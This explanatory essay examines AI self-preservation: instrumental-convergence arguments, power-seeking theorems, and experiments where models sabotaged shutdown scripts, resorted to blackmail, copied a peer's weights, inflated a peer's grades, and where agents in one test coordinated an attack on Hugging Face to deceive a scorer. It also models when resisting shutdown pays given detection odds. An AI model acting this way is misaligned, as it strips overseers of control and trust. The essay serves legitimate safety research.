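In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, logical rules or anything else. He assumes that the system has a goal, chooses the actions most likely to achieve it, and can predict some of their effects. An ordinary chess program meets none of these three conditions. It evaluates positions on a board, and its calculations include neither the computer's power switch nor the next game.

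### The shutdown calculation

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10 units to it and a 30 per cent chance of being shut down by somebody before it finishes. It can prevent the shutdown with certainty by giving up 1 unit. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7 units if it does nothing and 10 − 1 = 9 units if it protects itself.

In general, self-protection pays if

p × (V − V′) > c,

where p is the reduction in the chance of shutdown, V is the value of the outcome if the agent keeps running, V′ is the value if it does not, and c is the cost of protection. In the example, 0.3 × (10 − 0) = 3, which is more than 1. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, except that the last row builds on the one before it.

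| Situation | Do nothing | Protect itself | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 | 9 | Protect itself |
| The chance of shutdown is only 5% | 9.5 | 9 | Do nothing |
| Protection only reduces the chance from 30% to 25% | 7 | 6.5 | Do nothing |
| A successor has a 50% chance of finishing the task | 8.5 | 9 | Protect itself |
| A successor is certain to finish the task | 10 | 9 | Do nothing |
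| The same, but the agent also values its own survival at 4 | 12.8 | 13 | Protect itself |

The motive for self-protection disappears when a successor is certain to finish the task, because the agent would give up 1 and gain nothing. The agent in the last row still protects itself because it also has an intrinsic drive to survive, which the successor's work would not satisfy.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) accepts that losing one copy of an agent matters less if others share its goal. But he expects each copy usually to protect itself anyway, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The effect of this difference in certainty depends on how much protection reduces the agent's payoff. In the example, the agent does better by doing nothing if the successor is more than two-thirds likely to finish the task. If protection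 reduced the payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the successor would have to be about 97 per cent reliable. An agent that loses almost nothing by protecting itself therefore has a reason to do so even if it trusts its successor quite well.

A system that protects itself for the sake of a goal can have reason to sacrifice itself when a successor would pursue that goal better. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AI systems with the same goals, where the weaker might destroy itself to let the stronger take control.

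Bostrom similarly concludes that a program that can easily move between machines or duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Preserving its goal matters more, because future versions will work towards the goal only if they still have it. Such an agent therefore protects a pattern that moves between programs, much as the ARPANET's faulty updates moved between nodes.

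*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue it, because the goal is no longer the agent's. However, an agent that foresees the change still has the goal beforehand and may have reason to prevent the change. The objection also does not apply to the shutdown calculation, since the chess robot has the same goal until somebody unplugs it.

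Finishing a task should end an instrumental motive, but Bostrom notes that an agent that has made exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking that it counted correctly if it had nothing better to do. In the shutdown example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the task is unfinished. Avoiding a 30 per cent risk of shutdown is then worth at most 0.3 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.03. The agent would not give up 1 to avoid that risk, but it might protect itself if it had to give up nothing.

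### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The calculation covers one goal at a time, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about many. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a precise version of that claim for the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

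Suppose an agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state called Off and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in state A or state B. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the state in which it settles matters.

The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to Off, A and B in six ways. Off receives the 3 in two of them, so going left is optimal in two cases and going right in four. If there were 999 states on the right instead of two, and every state had a different reward, going left would be optimal in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

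Turner and colleagues define "most" in the theorem by taking any reward function, listing all the ways of redistributing its rewards among the states, and counting how many favour each choice. They do not need to know which reward function the agent has.

The proof depends on a symmetry. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first. In the example, swapping Off and A turns the only option on the left into one of the options on the right. If a reward function makes Off the best state, swapping its rewards for Off and A makes A the best state. Every reward function that favours going left can therefore be matched with one that favours going right. The reward functions that make B the best state also favour going right and are left unmatched, so more reward functions favour going right than going left.

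The full theorem compares sets of long-run behaviour, which can include repeating cycles as well as single states. If one set contains a copy of the other, and no other potentially optimal behaviour shares states with either, then most reward functions favour the larger set at least as strongly. A simpler result is enough for shutdown. If an agent could settle in several different states, then for most reward functions it will not settle in any particular one. An agent can never leave a shutdown state, so most optimal policies never enter one.

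Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player that immediately lets a ghost catch it can reach only one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

They also define a state's power as the average reward an agent can obtain from there by acting optimally, across a range of reward functions. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, whereas one that can choose between two gets 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Staying switched on increases power in this sense because it leaves the agent more states to choose from.

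### What it leaves open about trained systems

The results apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the current state. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but acknowledge that agents in most real tasks have incomplete information and that training rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment.

The theorem also counts every redistribution of rewards equally, while designers choose rewards for a reason. At the fork, a designer who gives Off the highest reward gets an agent that shuts itself down. Such rewards are in the minority, but the theorem doesn't show that designers are unlikely to find them. Turner and colleagues make this point too, and add that it may still be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking.

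The time horizon also matters. In the paper's example of a fork, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to go left as right if every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. This fits the first of the three conditions, that the goal must depend on what happens later.

Researchers have tried to make the theory fit trained systems more closely. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter that extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, summarises two later results. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies hold for a broad class of decision-makers whose goals can be changed. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

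Clark points out that the second result is a formal argument, not an experiment. It no longer requires the agent to behave optimally, but it assumes that training gives the agent a goal. Clark says it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The theorems give good reason to look for shutdown avoidance in a trained system, but they can't show that it is there.

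### Valuable to have, or rational to pursue?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom too quickly infers that an agent will try to get something from the fact that it would be useful to the agent. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to collect resources.

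To test the claim about likely behaviour, Gallow supposes that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants. A function D assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, W, according to how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent performs A. Gallow draws the values of D at random. They all have the same average, each is as likely to fall above the average as below it by a given amount, and none gives any information about the others.

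In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow concludes that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival.

He does find that the agent is biased towards preserving its desires, keeping more choices open for later, and leaving less to chance. The last bias exists because averaging over many outcomes evens out the random values. An act that leads to one certain outcome may be very good or very bad for the agent, while an act that could lead to any of 100 outcomes will probably be close to average. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several acts, and also the worst. This bias need not favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than ending it.

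Gallow's conclusion conflicts with Turner and colleagues' theorem less than it seems. In a single choice between two fixed outcomes, on and off, random goals favour neither. At the fork, however, an agent that goes right can then choose between A and B, and this extra choice produces the tendency to stay on. This is a case of Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open, which he says may overlap with survival in particular decisions but is not a bias towards survival as such.

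Clark answers Gallow by setting random goals aside and considering goals that require the agent to operate for some time. Clark argues that early shutdown makes success at such goals less likely, whatever goals other agents have. This seems right, but Clark concedes that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size. In the table, the agent with a 5 per cent chance of shutdown has an incentive to protect itself but still does better by doing nothing.

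Gallow also sets aside the possibility that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to perform that task. Finding out what goal a real system has acquired, and whether that goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, is therefore more useful than estimating the odds that a random goal would.

Arguments for convergence say that survival or resources "promote" almost any goal. Before any of these calculations, Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, we need to know what promoting a goal means. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, and on another, if it fits the goal in some way. Sharadin argues against using either account to support dangerous convergence.

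The question matters for the probabilistic account because "more probable" requires a comparison. Protecting itself improves the agent's prospects compared with doing nothing, but perhaps not compared with asking its operators to postpone the shutdown. The shutdown calculation avoids this difficulty because it compares two specified options. A claim about almost all goals and situations can't specify every option, so it needs more explanation.

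### Goals that somebody else controls

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, argues that supporters of instrumental convergence project the motives of evolved animals onto machines. In his view, an animal's many goals ultimately serve survival and reproduction, while the goals of a well-designed AI system are conditional, limited in time and under someone else's control. No chess program resists being switched off just before it can deliver checkmate. Designers could tell a system to pursue its goal only while it is running and always subject to further instructions, and could reduce its reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

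The chess program is a weak counterexample, because it has no model of shutdown and no way to prevent it, whereas Omohundro's robot plans across many games and can act on the world outside the board. Boudry's argument about design is stronger, because an agent that cares about its task only until somebody tells it to stop gains nothing by preventing the instruction. Omohundro could agree, since he says only that drives will appear unless somebody counteracts them.

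The rule against resistance is harder to rely on, because something has to detect the resistance. Suppose the agent in the original example has probability d of being caught resisting, and loses its whole reward if it is caught. Resistance is then worth 10 × (1 − d) − 1, compared with 7 for doing nothing, so the agent does better by resisting if d is less than 20 per cent.

The goal a system learns can also differ from the one its designers intend. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. A designer might intend the goal "finish the report unless told to stop" but train a system that has only learned to finish reports. If nobody interrupted the system during training, both goals would have produced the same behaviour there.

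An agent still needs the means to achieve its goal when someone else sets that goal. Fourie compares AI systems to beds, which have a purpose only because people give them one. He then applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity: achieving an end requires certain conditions, wherever the end came from. An agent that has to run a factory for a year must stay operational during that year, even if its operators chose the task.

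Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as a feature of advanced AI systems instead of trying to eliminate them. That seems too pessimistic about individual cases, since a reliable successor or a goal that allows for interruption can remove a particular motive for self-protection. But he also describes behaviour that only resembles the pursuit of an instrumental goal and arises by chance from interactions between training, users' inputs and infrastructure, so changing the goal would not prevent it.

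### Four sources and how to tell them apart

Survival-like behaviour can arise because unstable arrangements break down and stable ones remain, because replicators evolve, or because a system reasons that surviving would help it reach a goal. A system that learned from human writing may also imitate people who protect themselves. Boudry uses this to explain why a language model threatened blackmail in a simulated company. He argues that such a model continues a story in line with its training data and has no lasting wish to survive.

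These sources differ in how they respond to changes, so an observer can test for them.

| Source | What it needs | If the goal changes | If the threat changes | If the means change | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by stability | Arrangements that differ in how long they last, and time for the fragile ones to disappear | No change, unless the new goal alters the arrangement | No new response; different arrangements may last | No search for alternatives | Changing the interactions that keep the arrangement stable |
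| Evolution of replicators | Copying, inherited differences, and unequal success in leaving copies | The behaviour continues while it still helps copies remain | The old response continues until better variants spread | Replacements appear over generations, if at all | Removing the existing copies and preventing new ones |
| Instrumental reasoning | A goal about the future, a model of shutdown, and available means | The behaviour stops if the goal no longer depends on the agent | The agent responds to information alone, even about a new kind of threat | The agent switches to another method, or stops if every method costs too much | Changing the goal, or making shutdown harmless to it |
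| Imitation of human behaviour | Examples of self-protection, and a situation that resembles them | The behaviour continues if the situation still resembles the examples | The response follows the description more closely than the actual risk | Familiar methods appear even when they are useless | Changing the training examples or the cues |

An intrinsic drive does not have its own row because it is a kind of motive, not a source. Either evolution or a designer could produce one. Changing the task would distinguish an intrinsic drive from instrumental reasoning, but changing the threat or the means would not.

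Suppose an agent that is writing a report tries to prevent its own shutdown. A researcher could tell it that a reliable successor will finish the report, reduce the stated chance of shutdown from 30 to 5 per cent, or describe the same facts without the drama of a story. Instrumental reasoning is the likely explanation if the agent stops resisting after either of the first two changes, while imitation is more likely if it stops only after the third.

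No single test is conclusive. An agent that reasons instrumentally may keep protecting itself because it doesn't believe what the researcher says about the successor. A system that imitates people may stop because people worry less about leaving a job when a colleague can finish it. A researcher can learn more by separately varying the size of the risk, the resources protection uses and the successor's reliability, and checking whether the behaviour changes roughly where the calculation predicts.

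### When the sources mix

People's self-protection comes from several of these sources. Natural selection gave them hunger and a fear of heights, and reasoning lets them avoid dangers their ancestors never met, such as asbestos. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often also value survival as a final goal, so a successor who could do all their work would not make them indifferent to dying.

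Software could develop a similar combination. Boudry makes an exception to his argument for AI systems that escape human control and replicate in the wild. He expects selection to make these systems resist any attempt to switch them off. If they could also plan, selection would favour goals that lead to more surviving copies, and each copy would use its reasoning to pursue those goals. Changing one copy's goals would then achieve little, because the others would continue to spread.

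Similarly, imitation can supply a goal for reasoning. A model that has learned from fiction that threatened machines fight back might adopt survival as its aim when placed in a similar scene, and then plan competently to achieve it. It would pass some tests for instrumental reasoning because it would choose its methods according to the means available. Offering a successor to continue its work would not stop it, but removing the cues that resemble the fiction might.

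Reasoning can also start an evolutionary process. Omohundro expects agents to spread copies of themselves to different places as protection against damage. If the copies then diverge and some make more copies than others, selection will favour those that keep copying, whether or not they still serve the first agent's goal.

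## Do networks of AI agents act to survive when nobody asks them to?

An AI agent may protect itself because it reasons that surviving would help it achieve another goal, because it is imitating human writing, because it is treating the situation as a game, or because it has a stable disposition to do so. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly produced self-protection that nobody had requested, but small changes in the instructions often removed it. There is less evidence about whole groups of agents, and most of it comes from one security incident and one social network.

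### A simulated world with energy and death

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from 1996 in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. A language model chose each agent's actions, and the researchers tried eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The world had 30 by 30 cells and these energy rules:

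- Moving costs 2 units of energy, and staying put or sending a message costs 1.
- Reaching an energy source adds 50 units.
- Reproducing costs 150 units.
- An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy.
- An agent that runs out of energy dies and leaves the simulation.

The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive, reproduce or compete. However, it uses the words "die" and "kill", and at every step it lists the agent's parent, its descendants and its age in "steps survived". It also includes a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings" before the agent chooses an action.

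The researchers tested reproduction in a world with plenty of energy, where agents could neither attack nor share. They used only GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population of larger models would have cost too much. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units of energy, while some saved up more first.

Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, each agent chooses from a list of only six actions, and "reproduce" is one of them. An agent that chose at random would reproduce, on average, within about six steps of becoming able to. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk but report no such comparison for reproduction.

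To test behaviour under scarcity, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other agent at the start roughly doubles that. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
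|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages and spreads in the paper fit six trials per condition, so 83 per cent means five attacks in six trials. A model that attacked a fifth of the time on average would show no attacks in six trials about a quarter of the time. Even GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one would arise by chance roughly 8 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but two of the models it counts as larger, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked.

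In the last experiment, agents had to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. The researchers then put a poison zone in the way and warned that any agent stepping into it would die soon. Compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 50 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. It fell to 83 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and stayed at 100 per cent for the other three models.

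The models that always complied moved only about 7 cells north, compared with 13 or 14 when the way was safe, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that refused to enter the poison would therefore probably have failed at the task either way, so these results may not show agents choosing survival over their task.

### Does such a world already suggest the aim?

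Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They also suggest that models learn these instincts from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the instincts are genuine. A model that continues a text about a hungry agent, a rival and an opportunity to kill will often write a story about survival. One agent's notes included the phrase "colony viability", although its prompt did not mention a colony.

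Also, only a character dies in the simulation. The language model behind it keeps running on the same servers, so the experiment mainly shows how a model plays a character whose life is in danger.

The researchers argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because its original attacks reflected a real instinct, not strategic play. The opposite reading seems more natural, because the added sentence changed neither the energy rules nor what would happen to the agent, so a stable drive to survive should have produced much the same behaviour. In preliminary tests, milder wording than "attack and kill" made little difference, so that phrase alone does not explain the attacks, although every version still included energy, death and a rival.

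A better control would separate the words from the consequences. The first version would keep the same rules but call energy "the counter" and dying "leaving the grid", and its prompt would not mention age or descendants. The second would keep the original words, but the agents would learn from experience that running out of energy had no effect. If the agents are imitating, survival behaviour should disappear in the first version and persist in the second. The opposite should happen if they are responding to the threat itself.

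### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would prevent their own shutdown. Each model worked through a list of maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine.

Some OpenAI models sabotaged their shutdown even when explicitly instructed to allow it, according to May 2025 results in TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. Codex-mini did so in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models never did. Without the instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs, Gemini in 9 and Claude in 3, according to Futurism.

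Palisade later tested 13 models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the results. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over everything else, its rate fell to 2 per cent.

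Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different placements of the instructions, since Palisade tested them in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but in the runs without them, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown about as often as Grok 4. He also points out that shutdown in these tests interrupted a task the models were told to complete, and that none of the tasks involved significant harm.

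Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated what caused the resistance. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) report 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of five versions of the experiment. Their test was stricter than Palisade's. A model counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so even looking around first was a failure.

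| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No earlier instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instruction about priority, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the maths problems and did not know which instruction took priority. Gemini also often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown.

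This is a convincing explanation of Palisade's results, and Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models were trying to complete the task. But the experiment leaves two gaps. The third version both set a priority and explained how to comply, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The replacement version kept the clear instruction to comply, so it shows that the instruction outweighs any drive to survive, but does not rule one out. A better control would tell the model, after it had finished its task, that a newer model would replace it, and leave it free to object or do nothing.

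In the comments on the DeepMind post, a critic argued that the results are what instrumental convergence predicts, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs the incentive to avoid shutdown. One of the researchers replied that a goal users can override is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task. They disagree more about how dangerous the behaviour is than about its cause. If a plain instruction reliably removes the behaviour, the researcher's distinction matters a great deal in practice, although nobody can write an instruction for every situation.

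Another comment quotes a 2025 Anthropic test in which the models' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. In the original version, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later removed the models' assigned goal and told them that their replacement would have the same goals, but most still resorted to blackmail.

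Some models' reasoning included doubts that the replacement would really have the same goals, and some included the bare claim that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind got a different result in March 2026. Scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Anthropic's test lacks a control that gives the same facts about the replacement but leaves out the affair and the deadline, which make the emails read like a thriller.

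### Protecting other models

Protecting another model is harder to explain as a way of finishing one's own task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by Dawn Song at two University of California campuses gave models jobs at a fictional company. For instance, a model had to assess another model's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts included no instruction to prevent the shutdown and did not stress the importance of the task.

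All eight models the team tested sometimes protected the other model. They gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. Kahn reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and wrote that the peer deserved an appeal. Models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often.

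Some models also protected themselves more when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1 per cent when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found larger effects in a controlled experiment with four models. Information about a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

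Peer protection could help a group last even if no agent protected itself. Suppose ten agents each control one other agent's shutdown, and each independently blocks the order 40 per cent of the time. If the operators order all ten to shut down, four keep running on average, and the chance that every agent stops is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Operators who could switch the machines off directly would avoid this problem.

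Song told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. The team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve models. Claude's training may also have contributed, because Anthropic states in its guidelines for Claude that the company will try to preserve the weights of retired models.

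The setting may also encourage the behaviour. A document that describes a friendly history between two models and then a threat to one of them looks like the start of a story about loyalty. Three further tests would help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | A human employee faces dismissal | An ordinary data file faces deletion | The peer remains, but the documents describe no relationship |
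|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play about loyal colleagues | Protection continues | It mostly stops | It mostly stops |
| Too broad an idea of harm | Protection continues | It mostly stops | It continues |
| Caution about losing anything permanently | It weakens | It continues | It continues |
| A stable disposition to preserve AI models | It mostly stops | It mostly stops | It continues |

Kahn notes that the team had not yet tested whether models would protect human employees in the same way. The findings suggest that loyalty is not the whole explanation, since the models also protected peers with which they had a bad history. But those peers still had a history with the models, so the case in the last column remains untested. A stable disposition should also persist when protecting the peer makes the model's own task fail. Experimenters could test this by varying the harm to the task in small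 steps.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. It is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

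Nobody had planned this coordination, but the agents' training may have contributed to it. A researcher told the investigators that the training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. The agents also assigned work to one another, and some may have treated these messages as instructions.

The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked.

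Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Continuing to run was not among the seven motives reported. They did not check the classifications in detail and warn that their AI models made mistakes elsewhere.

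Many agents did the opposite of protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own tasks fail but would give the others information. One tried something that might reset its environment and never came back. Another agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, because it reasoned that its chance of success was already close to zero.

The shutdown calculation predicts this for an agent that values a run only for the score it can still earn. An intrinsic drive to survive should have made such sacrifices harder to obtain. However, these agents were not typical, because the group often looked for volunteers with little left to lose, and other agents pressured some of them.

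The group did more to protect its information than to protect its members. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. When environments began to reset without warning, agents apparently backed up their notes on the board. When a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published digital keys so others could check who wrote a message.

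These responses meet the definition of survival-oriented behaviour, although they preserved shared information rather than the agents themselves. The information helped the agents deceive the scorer, so instrumental reasoning is the simplest explanation. The agents that later rediscovered the board also adopted the practice of signing messages, so the practice outlasted the first group that used it.

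The board's reappearance can be explained without a survival motive too. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and new agents began communicating again within about two days. They had the same kinds of task and shared storage, so they arrived at a similar solution. On 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply and the attack died down.

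To test whether agents have a motive beyond their task, researchers could let a group build a message board in a sealed simulation, give every agent a confirmed passing score, and then announce that they are about to delete the board. Agents acting only for their scores would have no reason to save it. If the group backed it up anyway, researchers could repeat the test with models that had no training in collaboration to see whether that training was responsible.

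### Moltbook's agents and the people behind them

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger network without a shared task. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. People set up these agents and can tell them what to write, although the paper describes the forum as free of human users. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also describes weak or absent checks on whether an agent or a person operated an account.

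The forum became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded religions and wrote manifestos against humanity. One religion, "Crustafarianism", dealt with memory and identity, which could look like an early concern with survival. *Let There Be Claws* cautions that we cannot tell from public posts alone how much of this came from the agents and how much from human prompting.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous activity from human prompting. Agents that run on a schedule post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompting makes the intervals irregular. By this measure, the dramatic posts came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of direct human prompting. The autonomous share varied from 9.2 per cent at the busiest time before the site shut down to 47.9 per cent in the burst of activity after it reopened.

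Autonomous agents also rarely answered one another. Their reciprocity, roughly how often an agent returned another's comments, was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of interaction connected the whole network, but suggests that much of this interaction may be a superficial imitation of human behaviour online. The agents in the ExploitGym tests, by contrast, sent nearly 25,000 messages to specific recipients within a week. They had a common problem and could use one another's answers, whereas a Moltbook agent gains little from a reply.

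The shutdown of Moltbook was also an accidental test of survival behaviour. After a security breach, the site reset the agents' login credentials, and operators had to notice the problem and reconnect their agents. Of the previously autonomous agents, 75.4 per cent did not appear again during the study. Their presence on the network evidently depended on people maintaining their access. This does not show that the agents lacked any tendency to resist removal, because they may have had no way to log in again by themselves. A fairer test would warn some agents of a disconnection, give all of them a permitted way to reconnect, and keep their operators from helping.

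## Does competition among AI systems select for survival?

Most of Moltbook's autonomous agents disappeared once people had to reconnect them. People also decide which AI models to develop, copy and withdraw. These decisions could select for traits that help a system last, even if no developer wanted those traits and no system was trying to survive.

### From competition to selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in 2023. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

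1. Variation: AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and behaviour.
2. Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods or imitate a rival's product.
3. Differential fitness: companies and users copy and adopt some variants more than others.

If all three hold, traits that help a system spread should become more common. Many of these traits, such as accuracy or low cost, are harmless. But a system can also spread by seeming more useful than it is, or by being hard to switch off. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into its operator's daily work. The operator is more likely to deactivate the first, so integrated systems should become more common through persistence selection.

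Hendrycks then argues that a company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may fall behind competitors that do not. He therefore expects companies and armed forces to hand more control to AI agents and to adopt the most effective ones, even if those agents deceive people or break rules. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

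In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas claims that existence is the only ultimate goal any agent has. He imagines several AI systems that make paperclips, one of which loses that goal by accident. It no longer uses resources to make paperclips, so it gets better at existing and displaces the rest. But Berglas also says that people would turn off a paperclip maker that stopped making paperclips. His scenario therefore applies only after people have lost control, and selection for existence can't by itself explain how they lose it.

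### Breeders also select

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness typically comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what to breed for. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

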